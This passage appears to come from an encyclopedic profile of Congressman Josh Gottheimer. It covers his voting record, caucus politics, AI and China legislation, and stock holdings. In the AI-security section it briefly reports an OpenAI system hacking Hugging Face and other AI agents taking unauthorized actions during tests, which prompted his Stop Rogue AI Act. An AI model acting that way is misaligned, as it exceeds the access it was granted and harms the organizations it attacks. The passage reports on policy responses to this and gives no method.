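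Gottheimer replied that he wanted both bills and that New Jersey's roads and rail tunnel couldn't wait months for the second. On October 5 he said he was committed to "a commonsense reconciliation package" and wanted to protect its money for child care, preschool and climate from cuts. His promise in November and the vote that followed support his claim that he wanted both. His hurry in August is harder to explain. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat in the party leadership, said she was "mystified" by it, since the government couldn't spend the infrastructure money before the new fiscal year began in October. Morrison's memo suggests a better reason, although she was writing for No Labels and not for him. He also told The Atlantic that the White House supported his effort, which a White House spokesman denied.

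Progressives still had leverage after the August revolt, and they held up the infrastructure bill for two more months. They gave up that leverage in November, partly because Gottheimer's group refused to vote on both bills the same day. Holding out might not have saved the larger bill. Pramila Jayapal, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, believed that Manchin had never wanted to pass it and would have used another delay as an excuse to abandon it. But Manchin also wanted the infrastructure money for his state and his re-election, as The Intercept's *Jayapal Defends Breaking From Progressives’ Two-Track Strategy on Build Back Better* (2021) noted, so the threat to withhold it may have had some force.

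### The 2018 rules and the 2026 museum bill

The caucus had used a similar threat with more success in 2018. That July it proposed House rules called "Break the Gridlock", meant to weaken the leaders' control over what gets a vote. A bill with 290 cosponsors, two thirds of the House, would get a fast track to the floor. Gottheimer has complained that an immigration bill with 300 cosponsors, enough to qualify under this rule, died because Speaker Paul Ryan wouldn't bring it up. An amendment with at least 20 cosponsors from each party would get a debate and a vote.

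Nineteen members, ten of them Democrats, pledged not to vote for any candidate for speaker who rejected the changes, according to CivicStory's *How a Bipartisan Caucus Aimed to Change U.S. House Rules*. After Democrats won the House that November, caucus members repeated the threat and helped negotiate the new rules. The package was the first in 20 years to pass with support from both parties, according to *Suozzi Elected Chair of the Bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus* (2025), published by Rep. Tom Suozzi's office. The threat probably worked better than the one in 2021 because the House has to elect a speaker before it can do anything else.

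A vote on a museum bill in May 2026 showed how weak the caucus's voting rule can be. Malliotakis, by then a vice chair, had sponsored the bill to create a Smithsonian museum of American women's history. The caucus endorsed it, and 20 of its Democrats were cosponsors. Republicans then amended it in committee so that the museum could exhibit only "biological women". The amended bill failed by 204 votes to 216, with six Republicans against it. Malliotakis wrote in her resignation letter the next day that no caucus Democrat had voted for it. If so, Gottheimer did not vote for it either.

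Democrats said that Republicans had spoiled a bipartisan bill without warning, and the text on the floor was indeed no longer the one the caucus had endorsed. But House bills often change before a final vote, and the promise to vote together means little if members are free to drop an endorsed bill whenever that happens. Suozzi conceded to Newsday that his first year as co-chair had been difficult.

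### How centrist his votes are

The day after he took office in 2017, Gottheimer was one of four Democrats who voted with Republicans for a bill that would let Congress repeal many late-term regulations with a single vote, according to WNYC's *As 115th Congress Begins, NJ’s Newest Rep. Seeks the Center* (2017). His voting record since then has varied considerably depending on who was president and which party controlled the House.

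The best-known scores come from the political site FiveThirtyEight, later called 538. It counted how often each member's vote matched the president's stated position.

| Period | President | House majority | Gottheimer | Other House Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Trump | Republican, then Democratic | 38% | Most between 12% and 41% in 2017–18, and between 5% and 11% in 2019–20 |
| 2021–2022 | Biden | Democratic | 100% | Median 100% |
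| 2023 | Biden | Republican | 86% | Average 93% |

Gottheimer's 38 percent rate of voting with Trump is often described as the highest of any House Democrat in Trump's first term. That can be true only of the four years taken together, because in 2017 and 2018 about one House Democrat in twenty voted with Trump more than 41 percent of the time, according to 538 figures published by Good Morning America. Either way, Gottheimer was among the House Democrats who voted with Trump most often.

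The 100 percent score does little to distinguish him, because at least half of House Democrats had the same one. The majority's leaders rarely hold votes that would split their own party, so Democrats mostly voted on bills they already agreed on. In 2023 Republicans chose the votes, and many were meant to be difficult for Democrats from competitive districts. Only 54 votes counted toward that year's score, and Gottheimer went against Biden on about seven of them, compared with about four for the average Democrat. Democrats from districts that Biden had won by ten points or less averaged 84 percent, slightly below Gottheimer.

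These scores also leave out what happens before a vote. Gottheimer threatened to hold up the central part of Biden's agenda in 2021 and still scored 100 percent. Fox (2022), in *Who is N.J.’s most bipartisan member of Congress, really?*, made the general point that a score can't show a member's willingness to bargain with a vote. Nor can it show whether a Democrat opposes party leaders from the right or the left. According to PolitiFact, a Republican candidate in 2020 used the FiveThirtyEight scores to argue that the moderate Abigail Spanberger was to the left of Ocasio-Cortez, who had voted with Trump more often.

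Other measures put Gottheimer closer to the center. The Lugar Center, which looks at how often members sponsor and cosponsor bills with the other party, ranked him the second most bipartisan House member of 2021, behind Brian Fitzpatrick, his Republican co-chair at the time. The ranking reflects whom he works with on bills, many of which never reach a vote. Voteview, which estimates ideology from roll-call votes, rates him more liberal than 51 percent of the current House. Republicans hold just over half the seats, so nearly all Democrats are to his left.

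People who follow politics seem to see Gottheimer as a moderate whether or not they are told that he led the caucus. Clarke and Byrnes showed 2,326 people, mostly school board members, short profiles of Gottheimer and Fitzpatrick, and told some of them that the two men led the Problem Solvers Caucus. On a scale from 0 for liberal to 100 for conservative, the median rating for Gottheimer was 48 without that information and 49 with it. The information made Fitzpatrick look slightly more centrist. Fewer than 3 percent of the people invited took part, so the result may not hold for voters in general.

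Gottheimer is best described as a centrist relative to other Democrats. As of 2024, he had voted with his party on more than 93 percent of recorded votes, according to ProPublica. Like most Democrats, he supports abortion rights, same-sex marriage and a ban on assault weapons. He breaks with the party mostly on a few issues, especially immigration. He voted for the Laken Riley Act and cosponsored a 2024 bill to restore Trump's "Remain in Mexico" policy for asylum seekers. In February 2026, he was one of 21 Democrats who voted to fund the Department of Homeland Security temporarily without changes to its immigration enforcement. Days earlier, he had opposed another funding bill over the conduct of the department's agents in Minneapolis.

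He wants to restore the full federal deduction for state and local taxes, which matters a great deal in his district, where incomes and property taxes are high. He is one of the strongest supporters of Israel among House Democrats and one of the party's harshest critics of democratic socialism. He has said that the Democratic Socialists of America "are not Democrats" and want to hijack the party. In June 2026, after three candidates backed by that group won Democratic congressional primaries in New York, he and nine other House Democrats signed the Promise to America, a pledge to support capitalism and oppose socialism. The next month he said he didn't consider New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to be a Democrat.

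## The Intelligence Committee, AI policy and his investments

Since the start of 2025, Gottheimer has helped introduce at least a dozen bills on AI and Chinese technology, nearly always with a Republican partner. None of them seems to have become law on its own. Sabin (2026) wrote in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that AI bills in general "haven't gained much traction in Congress this session". Any bill that hasn't passed when Congress's two-year term ends on January 3, 2027 will expire. Gottheimer could then reintroduce his, this time as a member of the majority.

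### His committee posts

Gottheimer joined the House Intelligence Committee in early 2023. By law, the spy agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of what they do, so members see secret material that most of Congress doesn't. Members question agency officials, usually behind closed doors, and write an annual bill that authorizes the agencies' programs. They can't publicly discuss what they learn. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to the party leaders in both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee, a group of eight that doesn't include Gottheimer.

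He is the ranking member of the subcommittee on the National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and protects sensitive US government networks. A ranking member leads the minority's questioning and has a say in what the subcommittee looks into, but the chairman, the Illinois Republican Darin LaHood, controls its schedule. Gottheimer is an obvious candidate to chair it from January 2027, but he isn't guaranteed the job because the Speaker appoints the committee's members afresh for each Congress.

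Most of this work is secret. Gottheimer co-chairs one public part of it, the committee's review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. On July 21, 2026, he led the review's second public hearing, which looked at what the government had done about those recommendations and whether the agencies could warn of the next threats, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer (2026).

Since his first term, Gottheimer has sat on the Financial Services Committee, which oversees banks, securities markets and their regulators. In December 2025 he became one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic AI commission, with Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The commission drafts the party's AI agenda, teaches other Democrats about AI and holds briefings with companies, academics and civil society groups, according to his office's press release, *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House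 Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The commission is a party group with no more formal power than a caucus, though the release omits "Democratic" from its name, which makes it sound like an official body of the whole House.

In May 2026 the three co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they met researchers, students and labor experts and visited Lawrence Berkeley National Lab. *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, describes the trip as a fact-finding mission.

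### Bills on China

Gottheimer and LaHood introduced a bill in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI chatbot, from federal government devices. The ban would protect government data but would not apply to companies or private users.

The RESTRICT Act, also from 2025, would ban exports of the most advanced American AI chips, including the H200, to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to WRNJ Radio's *Gottheimer helps introduce bill to block sale of advanced AI chips*.

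Export controls on chips don't stop a Chinese company from renting time on the same chips from an American cloud provider. In June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act in response. Cloud companies generally can't give the government their customers' content or records. The bill would let them tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to US adversaries are misusing their services.

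Reporting would be voluntary, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). In the same release, Moolenaar describes a tougher bill that would "require" cloud companies to verify who their users are. The office's account of the legal change is more specific, so it is probably right. If so, the bill closes only a small part of the gap, because a provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, and a provider that never looks for misuse will have nothing to report.

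Gottheimer announced another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, on September 18, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Some of his other China bills have little to do with AI. Current law bars foreign tracking technology from new railcars but not from existing ones, even when they carry military cargo. He and Moolenaar proposed to fix that in April, according to a release from Moolenaar's office, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect U.S. National Security on Railways* (2026). In July he joined Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on a bill to let the government's Export-Import Bank support more kinds of quantum technology exports under a program aimed at competition with China. Lawler's office said in *Lawler, Gottheimer Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand EXIM Support* (2026) that two senators, one from each party, had introduced a matching bill.

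### Securing AI

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of June 2025 most clearly reflects Gottheimer's subcommittee post. LaHood, the NSA subcommittee's chairman, sponsored it, and Gottheimer, the ranking member, was an original cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI*. Under the bill, the NSA's AI Security Center would write a "playbook" for protecting highly sensitive AI systems from theft, covering weak points, threat detection, cyber and physical security, and plans for when something goes wrong.

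As his office's release *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) describes it, the bill puts duties on the NSA and none on AI companies. As its main example of the threat, the release says there is evidence that DeepSeek used "illegal distillation techniques" on American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and anyone who can put questions to a model can try it, so better locks and server security would do little to stop it. The playbook would be more useful against spies who want to steal the model itself.

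In 2025 Gottheimer talked about AI risk mainly in terms of China stealing American technology. By 2026 he was also criticizing the lack of rules for AI companies. When the White House published an AI framework that March, he objected in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026) that it "broadly blocks state AI laws" and called it a "half-measure", though he liked its parts on child safety and energy costs.

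In early June he responded to a White House executive order that set up voluntary testing of AI models before their release, led by the NSA. He said in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that "a purely voluntary framework means allowing AI to remain the Wild West". He cited Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as a case in which a responsible company had worked with the government to protect vulnerable organizations. But he argued that Congress couldn't count on every company to do the same because "there are bad actors out there". He called the stakes of weak guardrails "too grave" for anything short of comprehensive action.

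The American AI Security Act, which he announced the same day as the China FIREWALL Act, also covers NSA testing before release. Given his complaint in June, he presumably wants that testing to be more than voluntary. Such a requirement would also add to his influence, since his subcommittee oversees the NSA.

His other security bill that month, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is about AI agents, which are systems that take actions on computers and networks. He and Lawler introduced it after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other agents took unauthorized actions during tests. "AI agents are running loose in our networks, and nobody can see them", Gottheimer said. He added that AI systems had already hacked organizations "with no person at the wheel".

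The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for government and industry, would have to publish standards for organizations that use agents. An organization would keep a continuous, machine-readable list of every agent on its systems and check who built and who operates each one. It would monitor agents in real time for data theft, behavior outside their approved limits and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). It would also keep tamper-proof logs and be able to cut off an agent's access at any time.

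Most of the duties fall on the government:

| Who | What they would do | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Publish the standards within a year of the bill becoming law | Yes |
| NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Add the standards to existing federal cybersecurity guidance | Yes |
| Federal agencies | Build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents | Yes |
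| Federal contractors | Meet the standards when bidding for new work | Yes, according to Gottheimer's office; Sabin says the bill would "push" for it |
| Other organizations | Follow the standards if they choose | No |

For most private companies, the Stop Rogue AI Act is the kind of voluntary framework Gottheimer had criticized three months earlier. Federal contracts would give it some force, because the government buys a lot of software and a company that builds these controls for federal customers may well sell the same product to everyone else.

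It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The standards would help a company keep track of its own agents, so they might have helped OpenAI notice what its system was doing. They would have helped Hugging Face less, because an attacker's agent would not be in the victim's inventory. Hugging Face would have had to detect the intruder, which is harder than keeping an inventory.

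The bill's supporters include two AI policy groups and three companies that could gain from it: Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox sells products for the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from his office, quotes the company's chief legal officer praising the bill for promoting standards built on "existing internet infrastructure like the domain name system". The standards may still be a good idea, but the endorsements are weak evidence that the standards would work.

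Other members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. In July, Lieu, Gottheimer's co-chair on the AI commission, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. As Sabin describes the three bills, Gottheimer's is the mildest for private companies.

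Gottheimer then worked directly with Moran, and on November 24, 2026, they introduced the RSI Safety Act. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as a way to make AI development more transparent and give the government "needed answers" about it. Eighteen months earlier, Gottheimer had sought to protect American AI from China, while this bill concerns what American companies' AI might do by itself.

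### Promoting and labeling AI

Gottheimer also wants more people and companies to use AI. He sits on the Financial Services Committee and supports a 2025 bill to create AI labs at the financial regulators, where banks and other firms could test AI products under supervision. Firms would find out earlier what regulators will accept, and regulators would learn how the products work. However, a lab might be too lenient with the firms it works with.

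Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the AI Workforce Training Act, which would give employers a tax credit for training workers in AI, according to WRNJ Radio's *Gottheimer, Lawler introduce bipartisan bill to create AI workforce training tax credit*. Such a credit usually pays for some training that companies would have done anyway. In September 2026, Gottheimer announced a plan for schools that would fund AI labs and teacher training and limit screen time. His office's *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026) calls AI "a tool, not a replacement for critical thinking".

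In July 2026, Gottheimer announced an AI labeling bill with Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. It is his closest work on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. The bill would require all AI-generated content to carry a label in its metadata, the hidden information attached to a file, and the FTC would write the technical rules with NIST, according to his office's *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026). The labels would help platforms sort ordinary AI content, including ads like the one Gottheimer ran in 2025. They would be much less effective against deliberate deception, because a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata.

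### Technology shares

Gottheimer owns stock in companies that AI laws would affect. On the day he became co-chair of the AI commission, Shaw and Moore (2025) reported in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* that he held shares worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology giants that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The figure is imprecise because House members disclose their holdings in wide ranges. Some of his Microsoft stock may date from his job there.

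He also trades heavily. In early 2025 he bought millions of dollars' worth of Microsoft stock options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a set price, as Moore (2025) reported in *Gottheimer, Who Pushed TikTok Ban, Invests in Microsoft*. Gottheimer had helped pass the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, and Microsoft was bidding for TikTok.

The TikTok link is weak evidence that he was trying to profit from the law, although the timing looked bad. Microsoft was worth nearly $3 trillion, so buying TikTok's American business would hardly have moved its share price. The broader conflict of interest is more serious because Microsoft is a major AI and cloud company, and Gottheimer writes bills on AI and cybersecurity while receiving secret briefings on cybersecurity.

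His Chinese shares are mostly an embarrassment. He bought about $8,000 of stock in the technology company Alibaba in January 2025, according to Boguslaw (2025). He had earlier traded shares in the Chinese companies Baidu and Weibo, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congressmen responsible for national security rake in cash*. These trades are awkward given his warnings about China, but the Alibaba purchase was tiny compared with his other holdings, and his China bills have, if anything, become tougher since then.

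The question came up again in autumn 2026, when CNBC reported on his technology shares. He had bought chip stocks that October while working on AI and chip exports. His office says a third party controls the trades.

If a third-party manager chooses his investments without his direction, Gottheimer isn't trading on secret information, which federal law already bans members of Congress from doing. But he still has a conflict of interest, because he can see what he owns and knows which laws might help or hurt those investments. A blind trust goes further because an independent trustee buys and sells without telling the owner what the trust holds.

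Gottheimer pledged in 2022 to use a blind trust. Members don't have to report individual trades made within an approved blind trust, but reporters were still writing about his trades in 2025 and 2026, so at least part of his portfolio seems to have remained outside one.

In July 2026 he voted for the Stop Insider Trading Act. Lawmakers and their families could no longer buy individual stocks if it became law. The House passed it 232 to 198. Many Democrats objected that it let members keep the shares they already had and didn't cover the president or cabinet, according to Axios' *House Democrats rage over GOP stock trading "set-up"* (2026). Under the bill, Gottheimer couldn't have bought the chip stocks in October, but he could have kept his Microsoft shares, his largest existing conflict of interest.

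His bills don't follow a clear pattern of helping his investments. A ban on chip exports would reduce chipmakers' sales, and his criticism of the White House for blocking state AI laws went against what the technology giants wanted. The Cloud Security Act would be better for companies like Microsoft, because it would give them legal protection and, according to his office, no new duties. None of this shows that his shares changed his position on a bill. Outsiders also can't easily check whether any trade followed a secret briefing, because they don't know what he heard or when, which is the best argument for a blind trust.

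### Money from the AI industry

The AI commission has faced a similar complaint about campaign money. Its five members (the three co-chairs and two senior Democrats) received outsized support in the 2026 elections from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors, according to Goldstein (2026) in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. Goldstein argues that donors seem to have wanted to shape the party's policy. The article appeared days after Jeffries cited the commission on television as proof that Democrats were taking AI seriously.

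That is plausible, especially in Gottheimer's case, because he hardly needed the help. He had no primary opponent, plenty of money and an easy win in November. Donors who support a candidate like that are more likely to want a good relationship with him than to worry that he will lose. But they can want different things from that relationship. Some AI money in 2026 came from people who oppose strict rules, while Anthropic funded a group that supports regulation, so a total for "AI-linked" support can't show which way it would push him.
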